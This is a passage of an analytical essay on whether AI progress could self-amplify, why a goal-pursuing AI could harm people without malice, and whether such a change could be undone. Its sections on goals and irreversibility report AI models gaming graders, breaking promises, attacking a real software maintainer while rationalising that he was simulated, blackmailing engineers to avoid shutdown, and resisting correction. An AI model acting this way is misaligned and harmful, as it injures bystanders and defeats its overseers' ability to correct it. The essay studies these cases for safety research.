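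The self-amplifying phase can also end. As researchers exhaust a particular approach, the hardening rises until it outweighs the gain. Burtsev simulated this with illustrative settings in which, without any feedback, AGI would arrive in 2050 and superintelligence 72 years later. Feedback too weak to ever cross the threshold shortened that gap to 53 years. A brief spell above the threshold, which ended well before AGI, shortened it to 12 years. The strongest feedback he tried shortened it to less than six months, after which the number fell rapidly. These results are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the gain or the transmitted share.

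Companies can cross the threshold together even if none crosses it alone. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own work, and each gets another 0.3 from the other's published papers, software and departing staff, their combined number is 1.1. A regulator who checked each company separately would not find self-amplifying progress at either one.

### Estimates of r

If progress has been steady while the number of researchers grew, one can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this with historical data on three areas of AI research, counting the people who had published papers in an area as its researchers. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals were wide and extended below 1 in two of the three areas.

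Chan and colleagues worked out what these estimates would imply if AI took over all AI research. They averaged the estimates for the three areas, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and used 4.5 months as the current doubling time for training efficiency. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times faster than today.

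The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, even though some of them would probably duplicate each other's work. Other models of AI research cap λ at 1 for this reason. Setting λ to 1 and leaving r unchanged lengthens the 17 months to about 23, so the choice of λ matters less than whether r is above 1.

Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Compute grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. That would make r too high for a world in which compute stays fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools, which would make r too low. Chan and colleagues also point out that economists have tested this kind of model on industries growing by a few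 percent a year, and it may not hold for an industry that doubles its output every few months.

The growth model also assumes that enough weak researchers can match a brilliant one. Taken literally, this means enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and replaces the model's single condition with two, one for capability and one for efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by how fast people finish the tasks AI can't do, and if only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more and more tasks, so each needs a return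 above 1.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth and gets a rate equivalent to about 2.5 times a year, while staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4 times a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for staff, a ratio of 1.07, which is barely above the threshold.

The capability estimate relies on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and finds the length at which an AI model succeeds half of the time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this trend with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, and calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend due to growing compute, Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45,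 well above the threshold.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and describe past AI development. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. The share of simulations that produced an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

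Estimates of efficiency growth differ more than ten-fold. Models seem to become 3.2 times more efficient a year, judging by the price of a fixed level of performance on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for better hardware. But one of the four sources attributes nearly all of the progress from 2012 to 2023 to changes that help mainly at larger scale, leaving efficiency growth of only about 9% a year that doesn't depend on scale. If only that part continued once compute stopped growing, the return on efficiency would be about 0.1, and there would be no explosion. This is an extreme reading, since researchers could keep finding improvements that suit the very large computers they already have.

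### Can thinking replace experiments?

The two-condition model leaves out the limited supply of computers for experiments, which may be the most serious obstacle. Millions of artificial researchers would be of little use if they spent most of their time waiting for computers. They could choose their experiments more carefully and run smaller ones, but they would eventually have to test their ideas on large AI models.

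In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) study this question using companies' spending. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. If it is above 1, enough research effort can make up for a fixed stock of computers. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute limits progress however many researchers there are, and a software explosion would require ideas to become easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu think it fairly implausible that ideas become easier to find, because then human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

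They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Using the raw amount of research compute, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. They then measured research compute by how many experiments it could run at nearly the scale of the largest current models, since such experiments need more compute as models grow. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, effectively zero, which would rule out an explosion.

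So nearly the same data lead to opposite answers, depending on whether what matters is the amount of compute or the number of large experiments. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they acknowledge that the second estimate, the less reliable of the two, could be badly wrong. But the worry that the number of large experiments could limit progress doesn't depend on that estimate. Better algorithms don't obviously help either, because they make the experiments and the largest models more efficient by the same factor.

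The best reply is that human researchers already predict the behaviour of large AI models from much smaller ones. If AI systems doing research got better at this, they would make more progress with the same computing power. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, since small experiments may not show what works at the largest scale, and say that only more data would settle the question.

### Slow tasks, long training runs and bad feedback

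Thorstad also argues that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a computer program's running time is cut to almost nothing and the remaining tenth stays the same, the program runs only about ten times faster. AI research could have a similar bottleneck, such as negotiating for electricity or deciding which questions are worth asking.

This holds if the remainder stays fixed, but it may shrink. If it fell from a tenth to a twentieth, the limit would rise from ten times to twenty. The limit is also less strict if plenty of work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, a research effort in which people still had to do a tenth of the tasks could become about 370 times more productive before it hit the limit. Progress can therefore accelerate without complete automation, as long as automation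 keeps advancing quickly. Nobody knows whether it will, because there is no good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

Training a leading model can take three months or more. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculate, a three-month run would span about two and a half years of progress at today's rate, so the model would be badly out of date when it was finished. Companies could avoid some of this by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting again, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but it isn't clear how much either would help. The 17-month calculation doesn't account for this delay, so it is closer to a best case for speed than a central forecast.

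Data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Where results are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, developers already work around the shortage by having models learn from their own successful attempts. This method suits AI research fairly well but biology less well, because results in biology come more slowly and cost more.

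But the method works only if the measurements are sound. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon did the same. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. If something similar happened in AI research, false improvements would go into the next system, and the loop could stall while scores kept rising.

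### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he sees no good reason to expect their intelligence to then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers the prediction of such growth an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, machine intelligence takes seven and a half months to double for the first time but approaches infinity by the end of month 18.

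Growth that looks explosive often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations has instead projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Philosophers have defended the idea of an intelligence explosion with what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in his argument and describes how it could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever but never exceed their starting intelligence by more than about 21%.

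Chalmers supports the thesis by pointing out that a relatively small difference in design ability let Turing design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example, from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He also objects that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are fair. Chalmers also offers a weaker version of the thesis, which needs to hold only for some type of AI system and for a limited number of steps, perhaps a hundred. This version is easier to believe, but the Turing example doesn't support it any better.

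Estimates of r are better evidence than the anecdote because they cover years of research and account for new ideas getting harder to find. But a value above 1 in past data doesn't show that r would stay above 1 through many more doublings, so Thorstad could repeat his objection to projecting a trend.

His argument from performance has held up less well. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains, and challenges his opponents to name a measure that grows exponentially. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so each extra hundred points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. METR's measure of task length has grown exponentially since 2019, which makes it a candidate for the measure he asked for, although growing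 compute accounts for about half of the increase and task length is not the same as intelligence.

His point that ideas are getting harder to find is stronger. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so handing the research to machines won't remove it. Genewein and colleagues agree that the difficulty will probably grow, but they expect the supply of researchers to grow faster. The chip industry took decades to increase its research effort eighteen-fold. An AI company could run about twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving computers from other work, which it can do only once, or within weeks by installing new ones. This answers the objection for thinking but, as they acknowledge, not for experiments.

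Much depends on how large a burst of progress must be to count as an explosion. Thorstad concedes that growing difficulty may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe would require AI software to become about 360 times more efficient. By one estimate, researchers achieved a gain of nearly 7,000 times between 2012 and 2023, though with rapidly growing compute. Progress could therefore tip, and compress years of work into months, without ever producing the machines that Thorstad doubts.

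### One break or several

Even if AI progress accelerates, Genewein and colleagues suggest that it would bring a series of great changes, with breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another, rather than a single break when AGI arrives. They also expect feedback to weaken at some point, as it usually does in finite systems, which would turn an explosive curve into an S-shape.

Some of those changes would not need a self-amplifying loop. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves about 1.5 times, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times more efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute roughly tenfold a year. Even if the best models stopped improving, work that only the richest companies can afford today would become cheap enough for almost anyone, a change they compare to the industrialization of manual labour. People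 living through this might well call it a tipping point, although r could have been below 1 the whole time.

Self-amplification is also compatible with a series of tipping points. In Burtsev's model, a major scientific advance creates new room for improvement and can push the reproduction number back above 1. AI progress would then tip several times, with slower periods in between while researchers, human or artificial, looked for the next approach.

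## Why might the result be bad for people if no one intends harm?

A highly capable machine could harm people without hostility if it pursued a goal that did not take them into account and required resources they need. Philosophers have shown fairly well that this could happen, but how likely it is depends on which goals machines acquire. Experiments in 2026 found that training can produce goals nobody chose. Better training can remove some of the resulting behaviour, though not reliably.

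### Gorillas and furniture

Price explained the danger by comparing people to gorillas. In the University of Cambridge's 2012 announcement, he said gorillas are going extinct because humans control the environment in ways that suit humans and happen to be bad for gorillas, not because humans are "actively hostile" to them. Hui reports a similar remark, that advanced technology could become a threat once computers use resources for their own purposes, to the detriment of things that matter to people, such as environmental sustainability.

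Poachers kill gorillas deliberately, but a farmer who clears a forest to plant crops can harm the animals in it without having anything against them. The comparison also has a hopeful side, which Price didn't mention. The number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga volcanoes has more than doubled since the early 1980s because people decided to protect them. So a stronger species doesn't always harm a weaker one, but the weaker one's future depends on what the stronger one cares about.

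The argument that machines might treat people as people have treated most gorillas has four steps:

1. Capable AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and by staying in operation.
3. Developers can easily produce goals that leave out human interests, without meaning to.
4. If such a system and people need the same resources, the more capable side will get them.

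A system has a goal, as the word is used here, if it keeps adjusting its actions until it gets a particular result, whether or not it has wishes or feelings. A pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic but has no goals in this sense, so a system can be capable without having goals. But customers will pay for AI systems that finish long jobs without supervision, and a system can't do that unless it changes its plans when something gets in the way.

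An intelligent machine won't necessarily have a sensible goal. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples are counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. Similarly, a programmer could make a chess program play to lose by reversing the scores it gives to positions, and it would be as good at finding moves as before. The thesis only concerns what is possible, so it doesn't imply that anyone is likely to build a machine with such a goal.

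The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate ones. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives self-preservation, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources as examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot that has to fetch coffee and works out that it can't if it's dead. Another AI researcher, Steve Omohundro, describes a computer whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. It works out that more computing power, a supply of electricity and its own survival would all help, so it adopts these aims without anyone programming them in.

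How far a machine would go depends on its goal. A robot that only has to fetch one cup of coffee gains nothing by seizing a power station. The danger is greatest with goals that have no natural end, like that of Price's furniture-making "dumb optimizer".

Choosing a safe goal is also hard, a difficulty Price and Vold call the "getting started" problem. People would have to specify the goal precisely enough to be confident of the result. King Midas, for example, got exactly what he asked for and then couldn't eat. People are also confused about their own ideals, and different communities may hold different ones. Machines that copied human conduct wouldn't be safe either, since people do terrible things to each other and to animals. Price and Vold therefore want machines that are more ethical than people as well as more intelligent.

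The Midas story fits today's AI less well than it fitted the machines people imagined in 2012. A current language model would recognize that Midas didn't mean for his food to turn to gold, because it has learned from human writing what people usually mean. The harder problem now is making sure a model acts on that understanding.

### Could a superintelligence have a stupid goal?

Müller and Cannon think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to consider more than the task at hand. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. They doubt that any one kind of intelligence would enable a machine to threaten humanity yet leave it unable to question its own goal.

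Müller and Cannon point out that programs already play Go far better than any human and threaten nobody, because the programs know nothing about the world beyond the board. Omohundro's chess computer becomes dangerous only when it starts to think about electricity. But a machine that can think so widely should also be able to ask whether winning at chess matters that much, just as an adult playing against a small child may decide to let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved Go program that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but can't see that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. They find it arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first thought but not the second.

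Häggström replies that the program could consider both thoughts, but would reject the one about promises because it is false by the program's own standard. Intelligence involves avoiding false beliefs as well as reaching true ones, which is why intelligent people don't think the moon is made of green cheese. If a program judges good and bad only by how many Go games it wins, killing everyone is neither good nor bad unless it affects that number.

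He applies the same reasoning to a machine that maximises paperclips and considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The machine can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce, so it will nearly always keep its present goal. One odd exception is if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the first machine switched goals, and offered 10^17 paperclips if it did. The first machine would then switch, because that would result in more paperclips.

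This answers the charge of ambiguity well, because a single ability, planning towards a goal, explains both the bank robbery and the lack of interest in promises. But it assumes the machine has one stable goal by which it judges everything else. People don't seem to have one, and a machine that learned from human writing may not either.

Häggström concedes that part of his defence is circular, because it relies on stable goals of this kind being possible. Such goals might not be possible if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them would compel it to act on them. A superintelligence would then probably abandon its goal of making paperclips. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and Häggström is sceptical that they are all true. Even if they are, people might not be safe. If morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence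 might replace humans with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram. He puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10%.

A middle possibility, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, is that a machine's goals might shift as it reflects on them and eventually settle at one of several end points. Developers would then have to start the machine close enough to a good goal, but they wouldn't have to specify a perfect one.

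Müller and Cannon accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if someone designed or used it badly. Price's furniture maker is such a machine, so their objection doesn't rule it out. But their point about Go programs makes the example less plausible, because a machine that knew only about furniture could hardly defeat people who tried to stop it.

### Gorillas did not design humans

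Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the argument mistakenly treats the drives to survive and dominate as products of intelligence. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans got these drives from evolution. Machines didn't evolve that way, so their designers can leave the drives out.

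Russell's coffee robot is meant to show that leaving them out isn't enough, because a machine could work out that it has to survive. In an online debate with Russell that year, LeCun replied that only incompetent designers would fail to keep a way to add new terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaved, much as laws restrain people. He also denied that the more capable side always wins, pointing out that a virus can kill a person. He expected a specialised machine built to stop a rogue superintelligence to beat it, given similar computing power. These points are reasonable if designers notice the problem in time, but they assume that the machine wouldn't hide its misbehaviour or resist the change.

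LeCun's argument points to the biggest flaw in the gorilla comparison, which is that people design machines, while gorillas didn't design humans. People can choose a machine's goals, test how it behaves and keep only the machines that are kind to people, none of which gorillas did with our ancestors. This is reassuring only to the extent that developers can control the goals their machines end up with.

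### Goals that nobody chose

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing goals directly into them. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers want a model that does the tasks properly, but they may get one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. They can't tell the difference as long as the grader rewards the right things.

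Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured how much a model favours graders over users or OpenAI's leaders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders prefer a certain style of computer code and that users, or OpenAI's leaders, prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then used the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy used it in 30%, for example, the model would favour the grader by 50 percentage points.

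This gap tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. The pattern also appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, and then couldn't finish its task without the tool. What o3 thought the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in a late version than in an early one. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to cheat. On one feature of coding style, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

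OpenAI presumably didn't mean to make a model that prioritized its grader over its users, so this is a small but clear example of developers producing the wrong goal by mistake. Training for ability can have this effect by itself, though the experiment doesn't show how much of it safety training would remove.

A more alarming case came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether models could break into a simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations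 in nine of 43 test runs.

The software developer Simon Willison called this "entirely unsurprising", because the institute had given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Those conditions made it possible for Mythos 5 to attack an outsider, but they don't explain why it did.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It kept attacking in every replay they observed, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three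 of 25 replays.

The model often reasoned that its target was simulated, and gave bad reasons. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers suspect that the model was biased towards finishing the task, though they call their evidence for this fairly indirect.

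If they are right, the incident resembles Price's story about gorillas. Nobody asked the model to attack a bystander, and the attack can be explained without hostility. The model had a task, and the maintainer's project looked like a way to complete it. The replays are also evidence against the hope that a machine capable of ethical reasoning will behave ethically, since Mythos 5 could judge correctly and still act against its judgement.

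### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It addresses a problem from an earlier study, in which AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. According to Anthropic's summary of the same name, the blackmail rate was up to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and zero for every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to May 2026.

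Both Russell and LeCun can cite these results. As far as anyone knows, nobody built a survival instinct into Opus 4, yet it acted as if it had one. It may have reasoned that it couldn't finish its work after a shutdown, as Russell's robot does, or it may have imitated how people and fictional machines behave under threat. But developers later got rid of the behaviour in this test, as LeCun would expect.

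How Anthropic trained the model matters more than its test score. Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test improved its test results, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing its misbehaviour in the test to about zero, even though the model itself faced the dilemma there. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the paper, training on responses that included ethical reasoning cut blackmail from 22% to 3%, while the same responses without the reasoning cut it only to 15%.

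Such success is far from guaranteed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. That would explain why the model could call an attack harmful when asked and still go ahead with it, but they had too little information about its training to be sure.

### From present models to a superintelligence

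No current model could overpower humanity, so tests can't show directly what a superintelligence would do. But they have shown that training can produce goals nobody intended, and that good behaviour sometimes carries over from one situation to another. Both findings matter for stronger systems if developers keep training them in roughly the same way.

A weak model may behave well only because it is unable to do worse. AISI's researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios where the models could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 in only 8%. But when Opus 4.8 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm it might do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code and also mainly cited obstacles, while the newer GPT-6 Astra tried in 32% of runs.

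More capable models don't always behave worse. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, attempted delivery in 0.3% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of that improvement comes from better alignment, since newer models are also more likely to notice that they are being tested.

Severe cases also seem to be rare. In a separate review, Anthropic used Claude to check 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found nothing as serious as four incidents the company already knew about, all from cybersecurity tests. But such a review can miss cases because, as Järviniemi and colleagues note, a model's faulty reasoning can make a harmful action look justified to the person or system monitoring it.

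The largest difference between present models and the systems the argument describes is that present models pursue goals less consistently. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls current models' score-chasing "still somewhat incoherent", and says its account of how this might lead to human disempowerment is speculative. A model that cheats on one task doesn't necessarily try to gain resources so that it can cheat on the next. Instrumental convergence applies most clearly to systems that pursue the same goal across many situations for a long time, which requires much more than a bias towards finishing the current task.

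### What people would lose if it went well

Price and Vold think a "destination" problem would remain even if developers solved all this and built machines wiser and kinder than people. People who entrusted themselves to such machines might give up their autonomy. For example, the machines might stop us from favouring our own tribe over strangers, perhaps so skilfully that we never noticed the restriction. Price and Vold ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

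They admit that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress. Few people miss the freedom to keep slaves or to smoke in restaurants. But people debated those changes and made them themselves, whereas in the moral zoo the machines would decide. Mountain gorillas are in a similar position. They are much better off with human protection than without it, but they have no say in the boundaries of their park.

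A small version of the problem already exists in medicine. An AI system might allocate a health service's resources more fairly and efficiently than people do now, which would benefit patients and taxpayers. It would also reduce senior doctors' discretion. Most patients would probably accept that trade, but it would be harder to accept if the system also decided what counted as fair.

Price and Vold conclude that safety seems to require giving machines moral authority along with general intelligence. Developers could instead build machines that leave moral decisions to people. That would preserve human autonomy, but it would also give much more powerful tools to humans, who, as Price and Vold say, are far from reliably friendly to one another.

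## What would make the change impossible to undo?

People could probably undo the spread of machine intelligence for as long as machines depend on human labour and enough people are willing to accept the hardship of stopping them. Those conditions could end suddenly, if a very capable system resisted correction, or gradually, if people lost the skills, the power or the wish to manage without AI. The case that the change would be hard to reverse is fairly strong, but the case that it would be permanent is weaker unless people die out or machines no longer depend on human labour.

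### What "irreversible" can mean

Price wrote in 2016 that people need to "nail it the first time round" with AI. He added that, barring a calamity that ended technological civilisation without killing everyone, "we're not going to be coming this way again". But a change that happens only once can still leave room to correct mistakes. For example, a country can go on amending its first constitution for centuries after adopting it.

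Reversing a change can be physically impossible, as it is after an extinction. It can also require people to give up more than they are willing to, which is why nobody expects Britain to abandon electricity. In other cases people have the resources to reverse the change, but nobody is left who is both able and willing to do so. Many languages have died this way, when their last speakers had nobody to talk to and their grandchildren saw no reason to learn. Hebrew, by contrast, became an everyday language again after many centuries because enough people wanted to revive it.

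Apart from extinction, most of the outcomes people fear from AI would be hard to undo because reversing them would cost too much or because no one would be both able and willing to do it. These outcomes are less certain to last, since costs can fall and people can change their minds.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) makes permanence part of his definition of existential risk, which requires either extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. Losing control to machines could bring extinction or what he calls "flawed realization", in which a civilisation reaches technological maturity in a dismal form that nobody can fix.

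Bostrom also notes that if a nuclear war destroyed global civilisation, one might expect the survivors' descendants to rebuild it eventually, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why they wouldn't. It is fair to ask anyone who predicts a permanent loss of control to AI to explain why people couldn't regain it.

Even the idea of permanent loss is not entirely clear. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) asks whether to define such a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. If people had a one-in-a-million chance of regaining control from machines, their potential would in a sense survive, but nearly all of its expected value would be lost.

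An irreversible change need not be bad. Farming let populations grow far larger than hunting and gathering could feed, so within some generations most people could not have gone back without starving. Early farmers often had worse health than the foragers before them, but few people today would want to reverse the change. The doctors who eradicated smallpox hoped their work would be permanent. Bostrom even counts some ways of preventing change, such as a stable world government that permanently blocked new technology, as possible existential catastrophes. Whether the arrival of machine intelligence would be bad depends mainly on which goals the machines pursue, and getting those goals wrong would be more serious if the change could not be undone.

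### When removing the cause isn't enough

Physicists speak of hysteresis when a system, like a capsized canoe after the wind has dropped, does not return to its old state although the cause of the change has returned to its old level. The simplest equation that produces it is:

dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, h is an outside pressure, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. The system rests when the right-hand side is zero, or h = x³ − x. When h is 0, the system has two stable resting points, at x = −1 and x = 1, and an unstable one between them, at x = 0. At the unstable point, the system is like a ball balanced on a ridge between two valleys.

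Suppose the system starts at x = −1 and h slowly increases. At first x rises gradually, but when h passes about 0.385, the lower resting point disappears and x jumps to about 1.15. Bringing h back to 0 then only lowers x to 1. The system returns to the lower state only when h drops below about −0.385. These two limits are the values of x³ − x at its turning points, where 3x² = 1.

| h | x while h is rising | x while h is falling |
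|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

For AI, x might measure how far machines, rather than people, make the decisions that shape society, with negative values meaning that people make most of them. Then h would be the pressure to hand decisions over, from sources such as AI's advantage in cost and quality, minus the resistance from laws and customs. The +x term would represent self-reinforcement, where each decision people hand over makes the next easier to hand over, and the −x³ term would represent the limits on that process.

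A system with hysteresis can still be reversible. People could push h far enough in the other direction or change x directly with a sudden shutdown. At h = 0.3, however, a shutdown would have to move x from 1.13 to below −0.34, while a much smaller push of 0.45 would tip the system the other way. If the strictest enforceable law brought h down only to −0.3, changing h alone would never reverse the jump.

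This is only an analogy. Nobody has measured x or h for a society, or shown that societies have two stable states of this kind. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that catastrophe theory, the mathematics of such jumps, suits the subject, but she doesn't develop the application. The equation is still useful. Without the +x term, restoring the old pressure would restore the old state, so anyone who claims that the change would last has to explain how machine control would reinforce itself.

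### A single attempt

A machine could make the change impossible to undo most directly by resisting correction, as Russell's coffee robot has reason to do. A machine that kept gaining abilities while it resisted would become increasingly hard to stop.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warn of this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their thesis as the claim that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They separate the time before any AI could overpower humanity from the time after. Developers can study a failure and retrain the system before that point, but a later failure may leave nobody able to do so. To make the first system with that much power safe, developers would therefore have to use only what they had learned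 from weaker ones.

Lessons from weaker AI systems might not carry over to stronger ones. In the LessWrong discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one contributor argues that testing a system that could confidently take over is very different from testing one that couldn't, because the weaker system mostly has no incentive to turn against people.

In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares compares AI training to human evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat well in their environment, but once their descendants could make whatever food they liked, the same taste led to biscuits and crisps. An observer of early humans might have thought that they cared about reproduction itself, or that they cared about other things that happened to lead to it. Until humans invented birth control,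 both theories predicted that cleverer humans would have more children. Soares argues that AI that behaves well in training could likewise have good goals or merely goals that coincide with good ones for now.

Critics reply that developers can still learn a great deal beforehand. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a LessWrong post that defends the single-attempt argument, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who accuses Yudkowsky of equivocating between the claim that the first critical attempt must succeed and the claim that earlier experiments and failures can't teach anything about alignment. The post also quotes the researcher Sam Marks, who suggests that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to respond.

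Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project was this kind of survivable failure, because researchers could study it afterwards. The model's successor behaved better, which supports Christiano if its goals had improved, but supports Yudkowsky and Soares if it had mainly detected that it was being tested.

The strength of the single-attempt argument depends largely on how sharp the boundary is between systems that can take over and systems that can't. If AI went through a long period in which an attempted takeover would probably fail, some attempts might fail in public, and people would learn from them. A reviewer for Lawfare says the book leaves three questions unsettled, including what happens before the first superhuman system. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect some untested risk at the last step, but it doesn't show that the one attempt to make such a system safe will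 fail.

The phrase "single attempt" understates the danger in one respect. If any failure is final, every sufficiently powerful system has to be safe, not only the first. If each had an independent 98% chance of being safe, the chance that 50 such systems were all safe would be only about 36%. People could avoid this cumulative risk if an early success gave them a reliable defence against later failures.

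### Copies that nobody can recall

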